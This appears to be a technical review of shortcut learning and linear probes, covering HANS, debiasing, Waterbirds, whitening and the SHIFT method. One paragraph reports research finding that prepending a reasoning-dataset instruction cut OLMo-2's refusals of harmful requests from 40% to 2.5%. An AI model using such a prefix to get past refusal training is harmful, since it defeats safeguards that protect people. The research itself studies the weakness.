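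They also tried pairs from another dataset, which compared two things and used different vocabulary. The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Why a model picks one feature over another

Earlier researchers had used probes to recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. BERT would need this information to reject a subject-object swap, but it didn't use it after fine-tuning on MNLI. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that which of two features a model relies on depends on how easily a classifier can extract each one before fine-tuning, and on how many training examples separate them.

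They measured extractability by minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train a classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. With $K$ possible labels and $m$ blocks, the total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_i\left(y_{n_i+1}, \dots, y_{n_{i+1}} \mid x_{n_i+1}, \dots, x_{n_{i+1}}\right),$$

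where $p_i$ is the classifier trained on the first $n_i$ examples. $L$ is small if the classifier becomes accurate after few examples. Two features can both reach 99% accuracy in the end and still differ greatly in $L$. Lovering and colleagues updated the whole network when they trained these classifiers, so they were not probes in the strict sense.

In their first experiment, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2. In one version, the intended feature was the presence of a 1, and in another it was whether the first and last numbers matched. Every training example initially had both features or neither. The researchers then replaced some examples with counterexamples that contained a 2 but lacked the intended feature.

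When the intended feature was the number 1, which is as easy to extract as the spurious feature, the number 2, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which had a description length about 1,000 times that of the spurious feature, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the data were counterexamples.

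They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical sentences. For example, the intended feature might be whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious one whether the sentence is long. Across 20 such pairs of features, models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT and −0.50 for GPT-2). When the intended feature was the easier of the two, models learnt it even without counterexamples.

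This plausibly explains the HANS results, since word overlap is probably much easier to extract than who did what to whom, and MNLI has only 261 counterexamples. But Lovering and colleagues didn't test sentence inference. They also didn't vary a feature's extractability to see whether the model's choice changed, so they showed only a correlation.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) also found that networks sometimes favour an easy feature over a harder one that predicts the label better. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that the language model RoBERTa came to prefer linguistic features over surface ones, but only after extensive pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also favours features that are easier to extract.

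The bias also affects classifiers trained on a network's activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained classifiers on the activations of a network that had learnt both an easy and a hard feature. The label was related to both features, and when both predicted it well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

### Bias that remains readable after debiasing

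One might expect a model that has stopped relying on word overlap to represent it less clearly. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, usually found the opposite. They fine-tuned BERT both in the ordinary way and with several debiasing methods. These methods use a second, weaker model that captures the shortcut, and reduce the influence of training examples that the weaker model gets right. One of them, debiased focal loss, minimises

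$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\log p_m,$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label of example $i$. If the weak model gives the correct label 90%, the example gets a tenth of its full weight when $\gamma = 1$ and a hundredth when $\gamma = 2$.

Mendelson and Belinkov then froze each model and trained a linear probe to detect whether all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. They report the probe's compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a classifier, divided by the description length $L$. Higher compression means the overlap is easier to extract. The table gives their results for MNLI, with the debiased version that had the highest compression.

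| Version of BERT | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on non-entailed HANS overlap pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made word overlap easier to extract, and debiasing made it easier still, even though the model's answers depended on it less. Raising $\gamma$, which strengthens the debiasing, increased compression further. Results from probes for nine other linguistic properties changed little, so debiasing did not make linguistic information easier to extract in general.

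Two debiasing methods were exceptions on SNLI. They improved the model's answers on HANS but left overlap harder to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did. In six of the seven combinations of bias and dataset that Mendelson and Belinkov examined, the bias tended to be easiest to extract from the models that improved most, but each correlation is based on only six to eight models. They also tested each probe on the dataset it was trained on, so it is unknown whether the same probe direction would detect overlap in other text.

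A probe can still find a feature that no longer shows in a model's behaviour, because debiasing penalises the model's answers and doesn't require it to delete the information. Information about word overlap can remain in the activations, in a direction to which the output layer gives little weight. The model may even need this information, because one way to avoid the shortcut is to detect shared words and then check their order more carefully. Mendelson and Belinkov didn't determine which explanation is right, but they note that bias isn't necessarily worse for being easier to extract with a probe.

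A model can score well on HANS while its activations still encode word overlap, so a successful probe for overlap doesn't mean that debiasing failed. Control tasks wouldn't show whether the model still uses the overlap, but editing the overlap could, as editing the markers did for the X-ray networks.

The leftover information matters more if somebody reuses the activations. A developer might train a new entailment probe on a debiased model, using ordinary MNLI labels. Word overlap still predicts those labels, and it is easier to extract than before debiasing. If Lovering and colleagues are right, the new probe could easily pick up the shortcut the model learnt to avoid, though neither study tested this.

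### What has changed with large language models

Small, older models like BERT still fail HANS. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. A new method for finding and correcting shortcuts raised this to 54.3%, though results varied widely across three training runs. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailments, when only half are. Adding a formal description of each sentence's meaning to the input reversed this bias but hardly improved inference, as the models then labelled about 87% of the pairs as non-entailments.

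Large language models can also do the task from a prompt containing a few examples. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 with examples that fitted both entailment and a shallow feature, such as word overlap. The base model tended to follow the shallow feature, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to follow entailment, perhaps because that training had included similar tasks. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could still predict labels from the hypothesis alone when language models, rather than crowd workers, had written the datasets.

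Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a different shortcut, a link between a prompt's grammatical pattern and its subject. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, had its own sequence of parts of speech. The instruction-tuned models completed 92 to 94% of the facts when the prompt had the usual pattern, but only 40 to 51% when it had a pattern from another subject. With the usual pattern, they still gave the expected answer 90 to 93% of the time when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites.

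Neither meaning nor grammar alone explains the models' results. When the researchers filled the usual pattern with random words of the right parts of speech, accuracy fell to between 13 and 24%. The models may have depended partly on familiar wording or on the sentence being well formed.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not fine-tuned. On a version of SNLI, accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.61 to 0.46 for OLMo-2 and from 0.44 to 0.21 for GPT-4o between "in-domain" and "cross-domain" prompts. However, they counted a prompt pattern as in-domain if the model had already answered correctly with it. Some drop is likely for any model, since a model will usually be more accurate on a reworded prompt if it answered the original correctly. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm whether GPT-4o had been trained on the data from which they took the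 patterns. They did not test reasoning models.

In their last experiment, on safety training, OLMo-2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the researchers put an instruction from a reasoning dataset before each request. They attribute the drop to the instruction's grammatical pattern, because that dataset contains no refusals. But when they kept the pattern and replaced the words with synonyms, the model still refused 35.7% of the requests, so most of the effect seems to have come from the exact wording.

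## Bird images, backgrounds and the choice a linear classifier makes

Debiasing made BERT's answers depend less on word overlap, but its activations still encoded overlap. Conversely, a network can represent the intended feature well and still base its answers on a shortcut. The best-known demonstration uses pictures of birds. It concerns the network's last layer, which is a linear classifier, so it also helps explain how probes go wrong.

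### Waterbirds and its worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. The researchers cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted each onto a picture of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Bird type and background together define four groups.

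| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A classifier that looked only at the background would get every image in the two small groups wrong, so Sagawa and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy as well as the average. Their test set splits waterbirds evenly between land and water backgrounds, and does the same for landbirds, so that the small groups contain enough images to measure accuracy. They computed the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.

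They started from ResNet-50, pretrained on the photo collection ImageNet, and trained it on Waterbirds in two ways. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the worst group,

$$\min_\theta \max_g \ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\theta$ are the network's weights, $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss on one image. They tried each with the usual small penalty on large weights and with a penalty 10,000 times stronger.

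| Training | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual penalty | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 97.4% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |

With the usual penalty, the ordinary network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it generalised poorly to new exceptions. With the strong penalty, it could no longer fit every training image, and it did poorly on the exceptions even in training. Fitting every training image also limits group DRO with the usual penalty, because every group's loss is then close to zero and the method has little left to correct.

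Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy further, to 90.5%, by adding a term to the loss that gives small groups more weight, though average accuracy fell to 93.7%. Group DRO needs a background label for every training image, but the labels don't have to be perfect. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where hair colour is correlated with gender, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same strong penalty.

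### Refitting only the last layer

A worst-group accuracy of 60% could mean that the network never learnt to recognise the birds properly. To test this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, varied how often the background matched the bird in training. The table gives each network's worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same kind of birds against plain grey.

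| Training images | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network from the second row scored 20 points higher once the misleading background was removed, almost matching the network trained on birds alone. Even the network trained without any exceptions recognised 94% of the birds in its worse group. So the networks could recognise the birds, but the misleading background overrode that information.

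The bottom row shows that a network can have low worst-group accuracy without having learnt the correlation from Waterbirds. That network saw no backgrounds while it trained on birds, yet it scored only 75.2% when backgrounds were present. Unfamiliar clutter, or associations left over from ImageNet, can evidently reduce accuracy as much as a 95% correlation in the training data. The balanced network in the top row is a better baseline for measuring the shortcut's effect because it had seen the same kinds of background.

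Pretraining also makes Waterbirds a favourable case, because the network may already have learnt from ImageNet what birds look like. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on networks trained from scratch. In these *Dominoes* images, the top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half is harder to classify and shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The bottom half always determined the label, and the top half agreed with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

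When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied completely on the top half and got 0% in the worst group. To test what else they had learnt, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the activations of the last convolutional layer, using images in which the two halves agreed only half the time. Blacking out the top half would have been an imperfect test, because a black square resembles a 1 more than a 0. The probe recovered the bottom half with high accuracy for digits and clothes, even from the networks that had scored 0%. For cars and trucks, it did well only if the networks' training set had contained some images in which the halves disagreed.

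Kirichenko and colleagues propose deep feature reweighting, which uses that probe as the classifier. A developer trains the network on the biased data as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Since only the weights on existing features change, any improvement must come from information that the network already computed. They report that this greatly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and matched or beat the leading methods on the standard benchmarks with much less computation. On Waterbirds, they also found that the network's class scores were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, which is why changing the weights can suppress the background score and keep the bird score.

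The balanced set should consist of images that the network did not train on. Refitting on training images works noticeably worse, probably because the network has already memorised the exceptions among them, so their activations make them look easier to classify than new exceptions will be.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) refitted the last layer on medical data and found that this can improve results for the worst group, but that the classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. The method's design suggests two possible reasons. Refitting cannot recover a feature that the network failed to learn, as with the cars and trucks, and it balances the data only for cues that somebody has labelled. For example, a set of X-rays balanced by hospital could still have chest tubes in most of its positive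 images.

### Why high-variance features are cheap

A linear classifier trained on biased data gives a lot of weight to the background even though the bird is readable. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) partly explains this by the sizes of the features, and its argument applies to any linear probe.

Suppose that a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, as is often possible when activations have thousands of dimensions. Many weight vectors then do the job. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights settles on one of them as the penalty shrinks towards zero, and gradient descent without a penalty arrives at the same direction. This is the max-margin classifier, the solution of

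$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where $x_i$ is the activation vector of example $i$, centred so that the average is zero, and $y_i$ is its label, $+1$ or $-1$. The quantity $y_i\, w \cdot x_i$ is the example's margin. It is positive if the classifier is right. So among all classifiers that give every example a margin of at least 1, training picks the one with the smallest weights.

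Small weights favour features with large values. To see by how much, rewrite the problem in terms of the principal components of the activations. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along component $k$. Dividing each example's value on that component by $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ gives a new coordinate $z_k$ with variance 1, and multiplying the classifier's weight by $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ gives a new weight $v_k$. The two changes cancel in the score, so $w \cdot x = v \cdot z$ and the constraints stay the same. The quantity to minimise becomes

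$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Consider two components that separate the classes equally well, one with variance 25 and the other with variance 1. When $v_k = 1$, the term $v_k^2/\lambda_k$ is 0.04 for the first and 1 for the second, so the same influence on the score incurs a penalty 25 times smaller on the component with more variance. Holstege and colleagues call the resulting preference a simplicity bias, where a feature is "simple" if it lies along directions of large variance. They show that an ordinary fixed penalty on the weights has the same effect, because it also divides $v_k^2$ by $\lambda_k$.

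This notion of an easy feature differs from the description length that Lovering and colleagues measured, though a feature with large variance will often be quick to learn too. It also shows why a probe can fail to use a property that it could decode accurately. A background fills most of a picture and probably changes the activations a lot, while the difference between a gull and a crow may change them only a little.

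### How the exceptions get memorised

The max-margin classifier has to get every training example right, including the waterbirds on land, so keeping the weights small cannot be the whole explanation. If the activations contained only the bird and the background, a classifier that relied on the background would get every exception wrong. Real activations have many more dimensions, most of them unrelated to the task. Each example differs from the others by chance in those dimensions, and the classifier can use these differences to memorise the exceptions.

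An idealised case with 1,000 training examples shows the trade-off. The intended feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and always equals the label. The spurious feature is $+5$ or $-5$ and has the same sign as the label in 950 examples. Each example also has a noise vector with squared length 400, orthogonal to every other example's noise vector.

A classifier that uses only the intended feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so $\|w\|^2 = 1$. But the classifier can raise the margin of a single example by $r$, without affecting the others, by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to the weights. This adds only $r^2/400$ to $\|w\|^2$. Minimising the total $\|w\|^2$ gives a weight of 0.34 on the intended feature and 0.12 on the spurious one. The total is then 0.34, about a third of what it is with the intended feature alone.

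Every training example now has a margin of exactly 1, so training accuracy is perfect. The memorised weights don't help with a new example, because its noise is different. If its cue agrees with the label, the two features give it a margin of $0.34 + 5 \times 0.12 \approx 0.92$. If the cue disagrees, the margin is about $-0.25$ and the classifier will usually be wrong. The 50 exceptions in the training set did not stop the classifier from relying on the cue, because it could fit them with smaller weights by memorising their noise.

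The ordinary network trained by Sagawa and colleagues also had perfect accuracy on the rare groups in training and poor accuracy on them in testing. That doesn't prove that it memorised the exceptions in this way, since they trained the whole network and not only a linear classifier. But it does mean that a probe's accuracy on the exceptions in its training data is poor evidence that it has learnt the intended feature, so a developer needs to test it on exceptions it has not seen.

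### What whitening changes

Whitening, the step from $x$ to $z$ above, centres the activations, rotates them onto their principal components and rescales each component to variance 1. If a developer whitens the activations before fitting the probe, the quantity to minimise is $\sum_k v_k^2$, which no longer favours directions with large variance. The developer doesn't need to identify or label the spurious feature. Standardising, which scales each original coordinate to variance 1, is weaker because it leaves the correlations between coordinates in place.

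Margins give another way to describe the effect. For centred data, $\sum_k v_k^2$ is proportional to the average squared margin of the training examples, so the whitened classifier avoids margins larger than 1 and ideally gives every example the same margin. In a simplified model with fewer dimensions than examples, the only rule that does this puts a weight of 1 on the intended feature and 0 on everything else. Puli and colleagues proved this in 2023, and Holstege and colleagues use the result to show that the whitened classifier follows that rule.

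With more dimensions than examples, memorising can equalise the margins too, and the argument gets harder. For this case, Holstege and colleagues prove a theorem about a model with one intended feature, one spurious feature and $q$ noise features. For an example with label $y$ and spurious attribute $a$, both $+1$ or $-1$,

$$x_{\text{int}} = y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_{\text{sp}} = \gamma\,(a + \text{noise}).$$

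The noise in both formulas is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\gamma$ sets how large the spurious feature is. The attribute $a$ has correlation $\rho$ with the label, which means that they agree in a fraction $(1+\rho)/2$ of the training examples. The $q$ noise features are independent of everything else, and the expected squared length of the noise vector they form is fixed at $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. As the number of examples $n$ and the number of noise features $q$ both grow, the weights of the whitened max-margin classifier approach

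$$w_{\text{int}} \to \frac{\zeta - \rho^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{sp}} \to \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\gamma\,(\zeta^2 - \rho^2)}, \qquad \zeta = 1 + \sigma^2.$$

Take $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 5$, so that the cue is right in 90% of the training examples. Then $\zeta = 1.01$ and

$$w_{\text{int}} \to \frac{1.01 - 0.64}{1.0201 - 0.64} = \frac{0.37}{0.3801} \approx 0.973, \qquad w_{\text{sp}} \to \frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{5 \times 0.3801} \approx 0.004.$$

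Because the spurious feature is five times as large, its effect on the score is about 0.02. This is still tiny next to 0.97, so a new example whose cue points the wrong way gets an average margin of 0.95. Making the spurious feature larger doesn't increase this effect, since $w_{\text{sp}}$ shrinks in proportion to $\gamma$.

The theorem assumes that the training labels are exactly balanced, that the correlation lies strictly between 0 and 1, that $\sigma^2$ is above zero and the same for both features, and that the ratio $q/n$ converges to a value $\psi$ greater than 1. It also describes a limit, and finite samples can be far from it. With the noise level of the researchers' simulations ($\sigma_\epsilon = 20$), 1,000 examples and 2,000 noise features, an intermediate step of the proof gives weights of roughly 0.64 and 0.057. The intended feature still outweighs the cue, but by 0.64 to 0.28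 rather than 0.97 to 0.02.

The theorem doesn't cover the classifier without whitening. In the idealised case with 1,000 examples, whitening by the sample covariance would change nothing, because the ordinary solution already gives every example a margin of exactly 1. More data would help in that case, because 100 times as many examples in the same proportions would include 100 times as many exceptions to memorise, and the ordinary classifier would move to weights of about 0.98 and 0.004. The case for whitening over ordinary fitting therefore rests on simulations and experiments. In the simulations, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and still did much better than ordinary fitting when there were more.

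Whitening also removes only the advantage that comes from size. If the cue predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does, as in the example with accuracies of 95% and 90% at the start of this reference, a whitened probe is still likely to use it. The formulas show a milder version of this when $\sigma^2$ rises from 0.01 to 1. Both features become noisy measurements, the cue's effect on the score rises from 0.02 to 0.24, and the intended feature's weight falls to 0.40.

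### Whitening on real data

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI, where the cue is a negation word in the hypothesis. They then fitted linear probes to each network's final activations. On Waterbirds, whitening the activations first raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising, which means standardising did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA but not on MultiNLI. Newer networks gave similar results, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

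To check the explanation, the researchers measured how much each probe direction relied on directions of large variance, using

$$\text{rq}(w) = \frac{w^\top \hat\Sigma\, w}{w^\top w},$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the variance of the activations along the probe direction. The ordinary probes lay along directions of very large variance, and whitening moved them to directions with much less. That happened on MultiNLI too, although the worst group did not benefit. Negation words may not have large variance in BERT's activations, and a model may sometimes need them to judge entailment. So the experiments support the claim that ordinary probes prefer directions with large variance, but the spurious feature doesn't always lie there.

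Whitening can also be combined with refitting on balanced data. It further improved deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds, but not significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI. In the version of Waterbirds used here, the validation set that supplies the balanced samples has only 13 waterbirds on land. Each balanced sample can therefore contain at most 52 images, which may be few enough for even a balanced probe to memorise. Whitening reduced the performance of one of the other methods tested by 0.8 points on MultiNLI.

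The procedure becomes unreliable when the covariance matrix is nearly singular, which happens when the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies them enough for the probe to use them to memorise labels. In the theorem, the squared length of the noise weights is proportional to $\psi/(\psi - 1)$, where $\psi$ is the ratio of noise features to examples. This factor is 2 when there are twice as many noise features as examples, but 101 when there are only 1% more. Simulations with plain whitening also did badly when the number of noise features $q$ was close to the number of examples $n$. Holstege and colleagues recommend a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts each variance before dividing by it. On the real datasets, plain whitening and the shrinkage version did not differ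 significantly.

Whitening rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction, whatever that direction encodes. Some other methods keep only chosen principal components or delete features that people have recognised as spurious. Whitening requires no such selection, so it is easy to try when nobody knows what the shortcut is. The probe still needs a test on unseen examples where the shortcut fails, because it can end up relying on a different cue or on noise.

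### Whether a successful probe shows a linear representation

If the intended property can occupy a direction with little variance, a probe's success is weak evidence that the property is prominent in the network. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics for assessing this prominence. They contrast two kinds of network that allow equally accurate probes. In one, which they call a linear world model, the activations are mostly a linear function of the properties in question. In the other, the properties are readable but most of the activations' variance is unrelated to them.

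The first diagnostic, reverse predictivity, runs the probe backwards. It uses linear regression to predict the activations $f(x)$ from the properties $z(x)$ and measures the share of variance explained,

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - W z(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \mathbb{E} f\|^2},$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting coefficients. If one coordinate out of 100 equals the property and the other 99 vary just as much for unrelated reasons, an ordinary probe is perfect but $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ is 0.01. A set of $r$ properties can never explain more variance than the top $r$ principal components contain, so the researchers also report $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ as a share of that ceiling.

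The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, shows where in the activations the properties lie. It rescales the top $r$ principal components to equal variance and measures how much of that variance is linear in the properties. The third diagnostic is the test of transfer between visual styles described earlier.

The diagnostics were first tested on small networks trained to report two known quantities. Probes read the quantities perfectly whether or not training had penalised large weights, but $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. This fits the argument above about penalising large weights. If weights on low-variance directions add heavily to the penalty and the network is free to change its activations, it can reduce the penalty by increasing the variance along the useful directions. Someone who probes a frozen network can't change those variances.

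To study vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes of people and animals in each of two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld. Each scene has 12 position coordinates to recover, which work the same way in both styles. The table shows results for DINOv3-B/16, a network pretrained on unlabelled images, and for the same network with random weights.

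| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, $R^2$ | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The two networks look fairly similar under the ordinary probe, but their reverse predictivity differs about eightfold. Pretraining clearly organised the activations around the objects' positions to some degree, but the pretrained network is still far from a linear world model. The other five vision transformers tested gave similar results on the first two diagnostics. Within the DINOv3 family, probes were more accurate on larger networks, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of those networks' variance, so a property can be probed more accurately even when it is less prominent.

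A high reverse predictivity score is weaker evidence than a low one. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, DINOv3-B/16 scored 0.61 with random weights and 0.09 after pretraining. Simple properties such as position and colour account for much of the pixel variation in such images, so a random network that stays close to its input can score well without having learnt anything. Which of the two networks scores higher can also depend on how researchers code the properties as numbers, as it did in two of six cases.

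The first two diagnostics also cannot distinguish an intended feature from a spurious one, because they measure how much variance a property accounts for. The background in Waterbirds might well score higher than the bird.

Transfer between styles is the most relevant test for probes that have to work in new environments. With activations averaged over the whole picture, the correlation between predicted and true positions for the pretrained DINOv3-B/16 was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For its random version, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. Pretraining helped much less with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, whose correlation across styles was 0.34, compared with 0.31 for its random version.

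These correlations ignore the scale of the predictions. Before rescaling, the transferred predictions had an $R^2$ of −58.8, much worse than always guessing the average position. After the researchers rescaled them using half of the new style's data, $R^2$ was still only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. So a cut-off chosen in one style may not fit the other, even though the predictions preserve part of the ranking.

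Unlike the failures on Waterbirds, the drop between styles probably occurs because the network encodes the same positions along partly different directions in the two styles. The researchers sampled every position independently, so no other property of the scene could predict it in one style and cause errors in the other. Training one probe on both styles might fix the drop, but balancing the groups would not.

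## Occupation probes that read gender

Kirichenko and colleagues needed examples in which the background did not match the bird to refit the last layer of their bird classifiers. Sometimes a developer has no such examples, as with the early COVID-19 collections. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this situation and proposed a method in which a person inspects the features a probe relies on and switches off those unrelated to the task.

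The experiments used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced in 2019. The task is to identify a person's occupation from their biography. The dataset also gives each person's gender, which words such as "she" and "his" usually reveal.

### Male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues trained their probe only on male professors and female nurses, so the labels fit gender as well as they fit occupation. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

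The probe was a logistic regression trained on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For each biography, the researchers averaged the activations of the model's second-to-last layer over all the tokens (words and pieces of words). On the balanced set, the probe got 61.9% of occupations right. When the same answers were scored as guesses about gender, with "nurse" counting as "woman", 87.4% were right.

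Because the four groups are equally large, these two figures imply that the probe was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only 24% for female professors and male nurses. So when gender and occupation pointed to different answers, the probe's prediction usually matched gender.

### How SHIFT works

The method is called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It starts with sparse autoencoders, which the researchers trained for several points in every layer of the model to write each activation vector $h$ as

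$$h = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

The first step is to find the features that drive the probe. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much the probe's loss on a biography $x$ with label $y$ would change if they set the feature to zero:

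$$\text{effect}_i = -\log p(y \mid x,\ f_i = 0) + \log p(y \mid x).$$

A positive effect means the probe does worse without the feature. Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so they approximated the effects from gradients, much as attribution maps do for pixels. They found 67 features with large effects.

Next, a person judged whether each feature was relevant to occupation by looking at the passages that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when the feature was turned off. One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and made the model more likely to produce "husband" and "née", so the researchers removed it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

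They then set those 55 features to zero whenever the model processed a biography. As an optional last step, they refitted the probe on the same male professors and female nurses with the features still set to zero. The table gives results on the balanced set, where a gender accuracy of 50% is ideal.

| Method | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
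| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched the probe trained on balanced data, although its own training data contained no male nurses or female professors. The concept bottleneck also needs no balanced data. The researchers chose 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and the probe's only inputs were the similarities between each biography's activations and the activations for those words.

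For the two rows that mention choosing, the researchers used the balanced data to find the features or neurons (individual coordinates of the activations) that contributed most to predicting gender. SHIFT didn't use the balanced data, yet it did as well on average as the features chosen this way, and better in the worst group. The researchers couldn't apply SHIFT to neurons because almost none had a meaning a person could recognise.

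The team later repeated the experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. SHIFT alone raised occupation accuracy from 67.7% to only 76.0%, well below the concept bottleneck's 90.2%, but retraining raised it to 95.0%. Switching off the same number of random features made almost no difference in either model, so the choice of features mattered.

### Deleting the pronouns instead

A critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task is too easy to be a good test. Ten of the 55 features came from the autoencoder right after the embedding layer, where each token's vector doesn't yet depend on the words around it. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% occupation accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were switched off.

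The critique also reports a method without an autoencoder, which deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then trains a probe on male professors and female nurses as before. A probe on an early layer scored 93.7%, with 89.2% in the worst group, which is about as good as SHIFT with retraining. A probe on the layer that Marks and colleagues used scored only 86.5%. Deletion was clearly a strong alternative to SHIFT, though without balanced data a developer might not know which layer to choose.

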